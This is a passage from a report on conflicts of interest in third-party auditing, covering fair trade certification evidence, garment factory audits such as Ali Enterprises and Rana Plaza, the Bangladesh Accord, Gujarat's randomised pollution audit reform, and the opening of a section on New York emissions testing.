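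All three rivals were stricter than Fair Trade USA in many respects, whereas in forestry the FSC's main competitor is reputed to be more lenient. Jaffee and Howard attribute the difference to Transfair USA's long monopoly. While it was the only American fair trade label, it could loosen its rules without losing members to a stricter label. The stricter labels stayed small, though. The Small Producer Symbol had only nine licensed companies in 2014.

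Fair Trade USA's weaker labour rules are better evidence of capture than its decision to certify estates. If it left Fairtrade International to help estate workers, it could have given them at least as much protection as Fairtrade International did, but it gave them less. Certifying estates was not in itself a sign of capture, because Fairtrade International already certified them for other crops, and Fair Trade USA could fairly object that this was inconsistent.

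### The case for wider membership

The best defence of Fair Trade USA is that a modest rule covering many workers may do more good than a demanding rule covering a few. Jaffee and Howard accept that weaker certification can have significant benefits when large companies adopt it. Fair Trade USA's standards still banned the worst labour abuses and the most dangerous farm chemicals.

Limiting a label to small farmers also leaves out the people who work for them. A co-operative's members may get a better price while the pickers they hire earn no more than before. But this argument for widening the label depends on certification improving workers' lives, and the evidence for that is mixed.

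### What farmers and workers gained

In *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015), the economists Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet compared the prices that an association of Guatemalan coffee co-operatives received with and without fair trade terms over more than a decade. Fair trade sales earned a premium, but the economists estimated that producers' long-run gain was close to zero. Too many producers had become certified for the number of willing buyers, so each sold only part of its crop at the better price.

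Suppose, with invented numbers, that the premium is 20 cents a pound and certification costs 3 cents for every pound a co-operative grows. A co-operative that sells 31% of its crop on fair trade terms gains an average of 6.2 cents a pound across its whole crop, or 3.2 cents after certification costs. That profit attracts other co-operatives, which compete for the same buyers. Once each sells only 15% of its crop on fair trade terms, the average premium falls to 3 cents, which only covers the cost of certification. FLOCERT still collects a fee from every co-operative that joins.

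Restricting entry would be one remedy. Fairtrade International closed its scheme to almost all new producers of fresh bananas for two years from April 2024, according to FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance*, even though FLOCERT lost potential customers as a result.

A defender of fair trade can answer that a minimum price is partly insurance, so it is worth having even if it pays nothing in most years. Later evidence is also more favourable. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn studied coffee mills in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014 and found that certification was associated with higher prices and revenues, especially when world prices were low. Farm owners' incomes rose, but unskilled workers' did not.

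*Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda* (2014), a four-year study funded by the British government, examined hired workers. Christopher Cramer, Deborah Johnston, Carlos Oya and John Sender of SOAS, University of London, surveyed about 1,700 people in areas that produced coffee, tea or flowers, some with Fairtrade-certified producers and some without. Wages were generally lower in the Fairtrade areas, and the researchers found no evidence that certification had improved pay or working conditions.

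Fairtrade replied that the study unfairly compared areas of small, poor farms with areas with large estates that could afford to pay more. The researchers answered that differences in scale did not fully explain the gap. But they had no measurements from before certification, so the study is better evidence that Fairtrade failed to raise wages to the level of other employers than that it pushed wages down.

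These three studies compared prices, incomes, wages and working conditions. None checked an audit report against a second inspection, so they don't measure whether auditors were lenient. The auditors could have reported accurately on every producer. The hired-labour rules that Jaffee and Howard examined required employers to pay the national minimum wage, which is very low in many producing countries, so workers could stay poor even if their employer fully complied.

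Fairtrade International's own review of the evidence, published in 2025, is much more positive. It covers more than 120 studies carried out between 2021 and 2024. Of over 60 studies of economic effects, 87% found a positive or somewhat positive effect on co-operatives and farmers. Of 26 studies of working conditions, 64% found a clear benefit and another 28% found at least some. These percentages count weak and strong studies equally, and Fairtrade has an obvious interest in the result. The review also did not assess the accuracy of the scheme's audits.

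Fair trade labels have also been accused of lenient certification. Jaffee and Howard report that a labour-rights group accused Fair for Life, which has some of the strictest rules on the market, of keeping Theo Chocolate certified even though the company had interfered with its workers' attempt to form a union.

### The MSI Integrity review

Fair trade is one of many schemes in which companies and campaigners work together on voluntary standards. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying these "multi-stakeholder initiatives", reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It concluded that they were useful for dialogue and learning but had not proved effective at protecting people from corporate abuses, holding companies to account or giving victims a remedy. It blamed the influence of companies and the lack of power among the workers and communities the schemes were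 supposed to protect. It called for binding regulation alongside schemes led by those workers and communities.

Defenders of the schemes object that the review gives a single verdict on organisations with very different rules and purposes, and that many were meant to supplement the law, not replace it. The review also relied heavily on how schemes were designed and governed, which can show that a scheme is open to capture but not how much harm resulted. Fairtrade International shows why the differences between schemes matter. Small producers had no vote when it was founded in 1997 but won half the votes in its General Assembly after more than a decade of pressure, though most of its income still depends on what the brands sell.

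## Factory audits: certificates before disasters and what 17,000 inspections show

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed about 260 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including health and safety. Clothing brands often order private inspections of working conditions, called social audits, at their suppliers' factories, and sometimes pay for them. Researchers can therefore compare audits that brands paid for with audits that factories paid for, which they can't easily do in forestry or fair trade.

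### Ali Enterprises and its certificate

The non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) owns the SA8000 standard, and a related body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredits the certifiers. RINA, the Italian firm whose forestry accreditation ASI suspended in 2024, was the certifier in this case. It subcontracted the inspection to a Pakistani company, RI&CA. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August without ever visiting. SAAS had not accredited RI&CA, which approved an unusually high share of the Pakistani factories it audited.

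Local factory owners or foreign buyers usually hire such auditors, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report from ECCHR, a Berlin-based human rights organisation. *Responsibility Outsourced*, a report by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, describes an offer by Pakistan's government to pay for a factory's audit if the factory obtained the certificate. A factory that failed would have to pay for the audit itself, so it had even more reason to want a lenient auditor. SAAS recognised the conflict of interest but left certifiers to use their own judgement. The offer was open to factories in general, and the AFL-CIO does not trace a payment to Ali Enterprises.

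A federal inquiry after the fire found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor and an illegally built wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Grids on the windows trapped people inside. The audit report had described several safe escape routes and enough firefighting equipment, according to ECCHR's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018). The complainants said the only available extinguisher did not work and the auditors had also missed child labour and excessive overtime. Survivors told The New York Times that they had lied to auditors under threat of dismissal.

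ECCHR also reported an allegation that RI&CA's inspectors had never entered the factory. In a 2013 letter described by Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA said photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans.

RINA maintained that the factory complied with SA8000 when it was audited and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. It also argued that a certifier can't verify what a factory does from day to day. This is a plausible explanation for the doors, which a manager can lock at any time, but a weaker one for the mezzanine, unless someone built it after the audit.

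Client payment does not fully explain what went wrong either. The German discount retailer KiK was the factory's main customer and had commissioned its own audits. KiK said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". If the hazards were already there, auditors working for a buyer had missed them too.

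### What the failure cost the certifier

Five days after the fire, SAI announced that RINA had voluntarily suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan. SAI later banned subcontracting there. RINA refused to release its audit report, even to the victims, whereas the FSC publishes audit summaries that outsiders can check for leniency. When labour groups asked which other brands had bought from the factory, SAI cited confidentiality. The families needed those names to seek compensation.

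KiK paid $1 million in emergency relief. In 2016, after a long campaign and mediation by the International Labour Organization, it agreed to pay another $5.15 million. The families began to receive pensions in 2018. SAI, SAAS and RINA had paid them nothing by then, according to Clean Clothes Campaign.

Legal action has had little effect on the certifier. A prosecutor in Turin opened a criminal investigation into RINA's role, and the case moved in early 2016 to Genoa, where RINA is based. In 2018 survivors and campaign groups also complained to Italy's National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD records that mediation in 2019 produced a settlement, which the complainants signed and RINA did not. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that RINA saw the payments to families as the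 biggest obstacle.

The office's final statement, excerpted in the Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020), recommended more careful checks in high-risk countries and a "humanitarian gesture" that would not imply liability. Such offices can't order a company to pay. RINA withheld its consent to publish the conciliator's report.

A Pakistani trial court ruled in 2020 that two men had started the fire deliberately after the owners refused to pay extortion money, and sentenced both to death (The Express Tribune, *Baldia factory fire convicts appeal ATC verdict*, 2020). The Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, and the judges observed that investigators had produced no evidence that chemicals were used to start the fire (Abbasi, *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*). Whether it was arson matters little for judging the audit, because SA8000 auditors are expected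 to check that workers can escape a fire however it starts.

### Rana Plaza

Seven months after the Karachi fire, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Its upper floors had been added illegally, and the building was not designed for the weight and vibration of factory machinery. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered the garment workers back inside.

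Social auditors had inspected factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights complained to the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an auditing scheme used by retailers, that an audit by the German firm TÜV Rheinland was deficient. Another firm, Bureau Veritas, had audited a factory there for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Social audits mainly cover matters such as wages, working hours and fire exits, and Loblaw had not hired Bureau Veritas to inspect the structure. Victims sued both companies in Ontario, but the courts dismissed the case.

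An auditor could therefore have reported accurately on everything in the contract without examining the columns that gave way. Rana Plaza better illustrates the danger of narrow audits than of lenient ones. A stricter social auditor might have found more unpaid overtime, but preventing the collapse required a structural engineer.

### Nearly 17,000 audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines ordinary audits rather than the worst ones, which disasters draw attention to. It analyses 16,795 audits from the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which asked to remain anonymous. The audits took place between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. About 70% were in China, and garments were the most common product.

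They measured the number of violations an audit team reported, which averaged 6.5. They counted only violations of rules that the company said its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, such as those on child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety. This excluded violations of the right to join a union, so the study can't show whether auditors were lenient about them.

Because factories that pay for their own audits may be better or worse run than others, Short and colleagues gave each factory its own baseline and asked how reported violations moved around it when the payer or the audit team changed. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which in simplified form is

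**expected violations = exp(factory baseline + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)**

Each *x* is a feature of the audit, such as whether the supplier paid (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each *b* measures that feature's effect. For supplier payment, *b* was −0.084. Since exp(−0.084) is about 0.92, the model predicts 8% fewer reported violations when the supplier pays than when the buyer does. Other terms adjust for the year, the number of auditors, the number of previous audits, whether the visit was announced, and conditions in the country.

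| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Reported violations | Change from the average of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays | Buyer pays | 8% fewer | −0.6 |
| An auditor has inspected the factory before | All auditors are new to it | 4% fewer | −0.3 |
| Best-trained auditor has taken one more course | One course fewer | 2% more | +0.14 |
| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more | +0.35 |
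| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more | +0.43 |

More experienced teams also found more violations. The predicted number rose from 6.1 when the longest-serving auditor had two years at the company to 6.7 at six years, then levelled off. Neither a graduate degree nor an unannounced visit made a statistically significant difference. The second result is surprising, because a factory with several weeks' notice has time to hide problems or fix them.

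The effects are individually modest but can add up. In the model, an all-male team that is paid by the supplier and includes a returning auditor would report about 18% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. The gap would be about 24% if the all-male team's best-trained member had also taken four fewer courses.

Short and colleagues offer explanations for the returning-auditor effect and the gender gap that don't involve money. The first effect is consistent with familiarity making auditors lenient, but they suggest another reason, which is that auditors tend to look again at the problems they found last time, whereas newcomers notice different ones. For the gender gap, they cite interviews in which auditors said that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to female auditors, while male managers may be less open with them.

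### Does the payment cause the leniency?

The 8% figure is less reliable than the results for training and team composition. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned auditors according to language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so logistics partly determined which team a factory got. But buyers nearly always decided who would pay for the audit, and their reasons may also have affected the findings.

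A brand that pays for audits itself may care more about working conditions and ask for a more thorough inspection. The model adjusts for the country where the buyer has its headquarters, but not for each individual buyer. Also, if a brand makes a factory start paying for audits once it trusts the managers, the factory may actually have fewer violations by then.

Short and colleagues partly address this. Interviewees told them that buyers did not decide who paid based on a factory's violations, its rate of improvement or its managers' attitude. The gap also persisted, at about 6%, when they excluded audits under outside schemes, where factories might have chosen the auditor themselves. They still could not rule out hidden differences and called for randomised experiments, which a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat had already shown to be possible.

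The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of roughly 3% to 13% fewer violations. There was no back-check to show how many violations each factory really had, so even the buyer-paid audits may have missed many.

The 8% figure may also understate the effect of a fully client-paid system. Brands usually selected the auditing firm even when the supplier paid, so a strict auditor could annoy the factory without necessarily losing the contract. Short and colleagues studied a single auditing firm, so they could not observe factories shopping between firms. In forestry, where the audited company chooses its certifier, Isman found much wider gaps between certifiers. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays.

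### In-house and outsourced auditors

A brand can also send its own employees to inspect its suppliers. In a chapter of *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* written with Short and Toffel, Palmarozzo (2023) used the records of a global apparel brand that relied on both its own staff and outside auditors. The brand's staff reported more violations than the outside auditors did.

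This conflicts with the usual view that more independence makes an audit better. Palmarozzo distinguishes between "shilling" (covering up for the audited firm) and "shirking" (cutting corners to save effort). Independence reduces the temptation to shill but can make shirking easier, because the brand has less control over an outside firm than over its own employees. A brand that wants to know what is happening in a factory may do better with inspectors it can supervise closely.

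The brand could also get better work from outside firms. They reported more when the brand's employees were auditing other factories in the same market, perhaps because the brand could then compare the reports. Audits also improved when a different organisation had done the previous one, beyond any gain from changing the individual auditors.

The result does not support letting factories audit themselves, because the in-house auditors worked for the brand that bought from the factories, and the brand could lose its reputation if a supplier's abuses came to light. Some of the difference could also reflect the factories rather than the auditors, for instance if the brand sent its own staff to its most troubled suppliers.

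### Falsified records and frightened workers

Even a strict auditor depends on what the factory shows, and some factories keep a false set of payroll and working-time records for auditors. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, examined tens of thousands of audits for *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) and found that almost half relied on falsified or unreliable information. Changing who pays for audits would not by itself stop factories from falsifying records, although it might give auditors more reason to question them. Training auditors is a more direct remedy, and the courses that Short and colleagues counted included instruction in detecting manipulated payrolls.

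Interviews with workers can expose false records, but only if the workers feel safe. *Responsibility Outsourced* describes the Avandia garment factory in Guatemala, which was certified by a programme called WRAP from 2005 until January 2011. During that time, the US government documented that the factory had illegally fired workers who were trying to form a union. When a WRAP auditor visited in October 2010 and insisted on interviewing workers inside the factory, one woman described the firings and threats. Within a week she received a written death threat that accused her of informing the auditors. WRAP proposed an improvement plan in response, which the factory rejected, and the certificate apparently stayed valid for about three more months.

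In this case the auditor heard about the abuse, so the failure came afterwards. A brand has more influence over how a factory responds if the factory depends on its orders. In another chapter, Palmarozzo found that suppliers were more likely to fix violations when they sold more of their output to the brand auditing them, and when the brand had more alternative suppliers.

### The Bangladesh Accord

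The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, changed how inspectors were paid and what happened after they reported their findings. It was a legally binding contract between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

The brands paid into a central pool in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The Accord used the money to employ its own engineers under an independent chief inspector, so no factory could choose its inspector. The engineers inspected structures, wiring and fire safety, which most social auditors were not qualified to do. The Accord published a report and repair plan for each factory. Brands and unions had equal votes on the committee that ran the Accord.

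If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. In return, brands had to negotiate terms that let factories afford the repairs. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations, and in January 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million, most of it to make factories safer.

In the first round of inspections, completed in 2014, engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. By 2021 the programme had carried out some 38,000 inspections in about 1,600 factories employing around two million people. It counted about 120,000 hazards as fixed. Accord brands had stopped doing business with nearly 200 factories because they failed to meet the programme's safety requirements.

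Repairs were slow, however. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections, but only a small minority had finished every repair. The scope also had gaps. In 2017, a boiler explosion killed 13 people at the Multifabs factory. The Accord had inspected the factory, but the Accord's engineers were not yet checking boilers. The programme also excluded wages, working hours and factories that did not supply its brands.

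The results can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, because the Accord introduced specialist engineers, public reports, union votes and a credible threat of lost orders at the same time, without a comparison group. The number of hazards it found shows that earlier inspections, public and private, had left a great many uncorrected. The Accord also shows that buyers were willing to pay for strict inspections together, at least after a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza.

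In June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in Bangladesh. Factory owners, who had no vote in the Accord, hold a third of the seats on the council's board, alongside brands and unions. This gives the inspected firms a say in how inspectors work, although they can't outvote brands and unions if those two groups agree.

The binding agreement between brands and unions continues as the International Accord, which began in 2021 and expanded to Pakistan in 2023. Its current three-year version took effect in November 2023 and was due to renew automatically in November 2026 for another three years.

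## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised test of changing who pays

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat made pollution audits compulsory for heavily polluting plants, after farmers sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. Although these audits weren't voluntary, the case bears on voluntary certification because the plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as sawmills choose their certifiers. Researchers then randomly chose about half of a group of plants and changed that arrangement for them. This let the researchers measure the effect of the change directly, whereas Short and colleagues had to estimate the effect of payment on factory audits from existing records.

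### Audits sold for less than they cost

Under the court's scheme, an auditor spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons and measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

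Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (about $480 at the time), and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

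Honest auditors struggled in this market. Some of the most reputable had cut back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consultancy, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report for the trial's funder. These auditors said they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board did not follow up on them. The court refused and ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", as TaxGuru reported.

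### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 joined a reformed system with four new features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees per plant, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
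- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether plants would pay into one.

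To rank the auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared each reading with its back-check:

**score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings**

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. In an invented example, an auditor reports 140 units of a pollutant, the back-check finds 200, and the standard deviation is 100. The score is −0.6, which means the auditor reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately and gave the two averages equal weight.

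### How back-checks reveal the truth

The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same point in the plant and with the same methods, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that the colleges would back-check one reading in five, but not which ones. The colleges were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

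A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and its back-check proves little, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. But if auditors are honest, their readings should be higher than the back-checks about as often as they are lower. When hundreds of readings are mostly lower, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers did not warn these auditors or give the board the results. These checks measured leniency under the old system. The result may not be exact for the whole market, because the researchers chose many of the plants to cover auditors who worked in both systems.

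Plant operators knew when an auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen. They could therefore turn on their filters for the audit, in which case even an honest auditor would record a misleadingly low figure. This could explain part of the gap between the audit and back-check readings, but not the pattern the researchers found in the audit reports.

### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks.

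The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a client would have no reason to hide such a good result. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors saved money by writing down a figure just under the limit instead of measuring. If so, they were skipping work as well as covering up for clients, which Palmarozzo called shirking and shilling.

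The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. In the reformed system, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. The pattern was similar across all the pollutants measured:

| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
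| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it, so it would miss any false reports that were offset by errors in the other direction. The reform cut this difference by about 80%.

In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report. The reform made auditors more truthful about the plants that did file, but a plant could still avoid scrutiny by not filing. Adjusting for differences between plants that filed and those that did not shrank the estimated drop in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

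In a 2015 blog post, gulzar05 objected that nobody should need a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit. The direction of the result was easy to predict, but its size and the plants' response were not.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

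The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. Plants slightly over the limit made few cuts because they had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its electricity or water, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

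The average also depends partly on a few plants that had hired their own auditors and had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since these plants had a history of violations and their earlier samples had also given very high readings.

### Which change did the work?

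The trial tested the four changes as a package, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. News reports can omit some of the changes. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), for example, describes the more truthful auditors as randomly assigned and paid from a common pool, but doesn't mention that they also faced back-checks and could earn a bonus.

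Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit in the reformed system. They also reported higher pollution there, by about 27 milligrams per litre on a common measure of water pollution with a limit of 30.

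The same audit firms behaved differently at plants under the two systems, so the reformed system did not do better simply by attracting more honest firms. The improvement also wasn't simply a result of higher fees giving auditors more money to do good work, since a firm could have spent that money at all its plants. But assignment, payment and back-checks all changed together when a firm moved between systems, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

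The evidence is also weaker for accuracy than for reported pollution. The same firms under-reported pollution relative to back-checks by about half as much in the reformed system, but that estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The bonus can be studied separately because it started a year after the other changes. In the first season of the trial, auditors in the reformed system were already reporting higher pollution than other auditors, so the other changes appear to have had an effect without the bonus. These auditors' readings then drifted down during the first year, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to plants becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump in reported pollution at the other plants.

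That timing suggests the bonus helped, but it is not experimental evidence. The researchers also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may have made them more careful even without the money. Part of the downward drift could also have come from auditors becoming lenient again, which the bonus then reversed.

Back-checks may also have mattered. Auditors hired by the plants they audited became more accurate after colleges back-checked those plants, perhaps because they realised that someone could check their work. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

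They also argue that each change would have been weak by itself. If plants could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for sampling. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or secretly take money from the plant. Random assignment and back-checks also affect different terms of the condition for when leniency is profitable.

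The factory audits partly support this argument. Usually only the payer changed in those audits, and the effect was far smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things in different industries.

### What it cost

The reform added about $400 a year per plant for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. Most of the $400 paid for work that auditors were already supposed to be doing.

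In the journal article, Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at around $1,300 per plant, including some spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. The benefit figure is very uncertain because they had no reliable estimates of the harm these pollutants cause in India, so they used the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters. In their longer report, they concede that they can't rule out that there was no net benefit.

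### The conditions that made it work

A reform like this needs a measurement that two people can make separately and expect to agree on. Gujarat's auditors measured concentrations of known pollutants by standard methods and compared them with a numerical limit. Back-checks would be less conclusive if the results depended more on an inspector's judgement, as they can in forestry, or if the thing measured changed quickly. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than these pollution measurements.

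It also needs many firms to audit and many auditors to choose from. The trial used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more audit firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could take. Any of them could audit a textile plant without long preparation. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where they must spend months learning a client's business.

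Finally, someone has to act on the reports. In the year before the trial, the board had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off the electricity or water of about 10%. In a parallel trial, the board inspected some plants more than twice as often, about three times a year. Inspectors found more violations and the board sent more warnings, but it did not impose significantly more of the costliest penalties. According to the preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly either.

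Even where these conditions hold, the trial lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually begin to collude with auditors.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian state* reported that the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed price for each audit.

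The board did not introduce the back-checks. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the trial, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reading through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. The researchers had not recommended the accuracy bonus to the board.

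Gujarat therefore adopted a different package from the one the trial tested. Auditors can't lose a client by being honest, but they have less reason to fear being caught skipping measurements. Random assignment continued at least until 2020, when a board order described it as the method for the coming year (Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020)). Without back-checks, the board has no direct way to tell whether auditors are still as accurate as they were in the trial.

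The only later assessment of the audit scheme concluded that its "very purpose" had been defeated. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the reports on 26 large industrial units for 2017 to 2019 and published the results in *Performance Audit of Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), in the chapter *Other important issues*. Only six of the reports estimated a unit's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The public could not see any of the reports.

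Auditors' readings also did not match those from the board's inspectors and from automatic monitors. The CAG did not say whether the auditors' readings were too low, so the mismatch does not show whether the auditors were lenient.

The board's capacity to act on the reports had also declined. The CAG found that the number of permits the board oversaw grew from about 21,000 to 73,500 between 2008 and 2020, while the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

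Besides the audits, plants across Gujarat have received devices that send live readings of their particulate emissions. J-PAL reports that, among factories with these devices in the city of Surat, those that joined a new market in pollution permits cut these emissions by 20% to 30% compared with those that did not.

### Other states and the national rules

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model. Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) described a true central pool, in which medium-risk factories would pay the board 15,000 or 25,000 rupees a year, and the board would choose their auditors at random and pay them. According to 3ie, neither state had put the model into practice by 2019. Neither had a body of independent auditors to draw on or a court order requiring audits.

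India's national Environment Audit Rules, introduced in August 2025, require auditors to be assigned to projects at random (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Auditors may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, or check work they did for it. But the rules also let auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, and don't explain how this fits with random assignment.

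The rules leave audit fees to later government guidelines. Mongabay-India noted that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. It also reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. Many boards may therefore struggle to act on what the new auditors find.

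## Competition among certifiers: car emissions tests and kosher food

Gujarat's reform took away the plants' freedom to choose an auditor. Many supporters of private certification want to keep that freedom because they expect certifiers who compete for clients to do better work. In two American markets, inspectors compete for clients who choose and pay them, with different results. Garages that test cars for pollution passed more cars where they had more competitors nearby. Kosher food certification, which once had a reputation for fraud, seems to have become more reliable as its agencies competed.

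### Emissions tests in New York

Many American states require regular emissions tests for cars, and most leave the testing to private garages that also do repairs. New York State licenses the garages and fixes the price of a test. When Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a test cost about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass.

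Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 stations carried out between 2007 and 2010. In these tests, the inspector reads fault records from the car's onboard computer. An inspector who wants to pass a dirty car can erase the records beforehand or take the reading from a clean car of the same model.

The test fee is small compared with the repair work that a loyal customer brings. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and the garage typically keeps about half of that as gross margin. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A garage could earn money by repairing a car it had failed, but the driver was free to take the car elsewhere.

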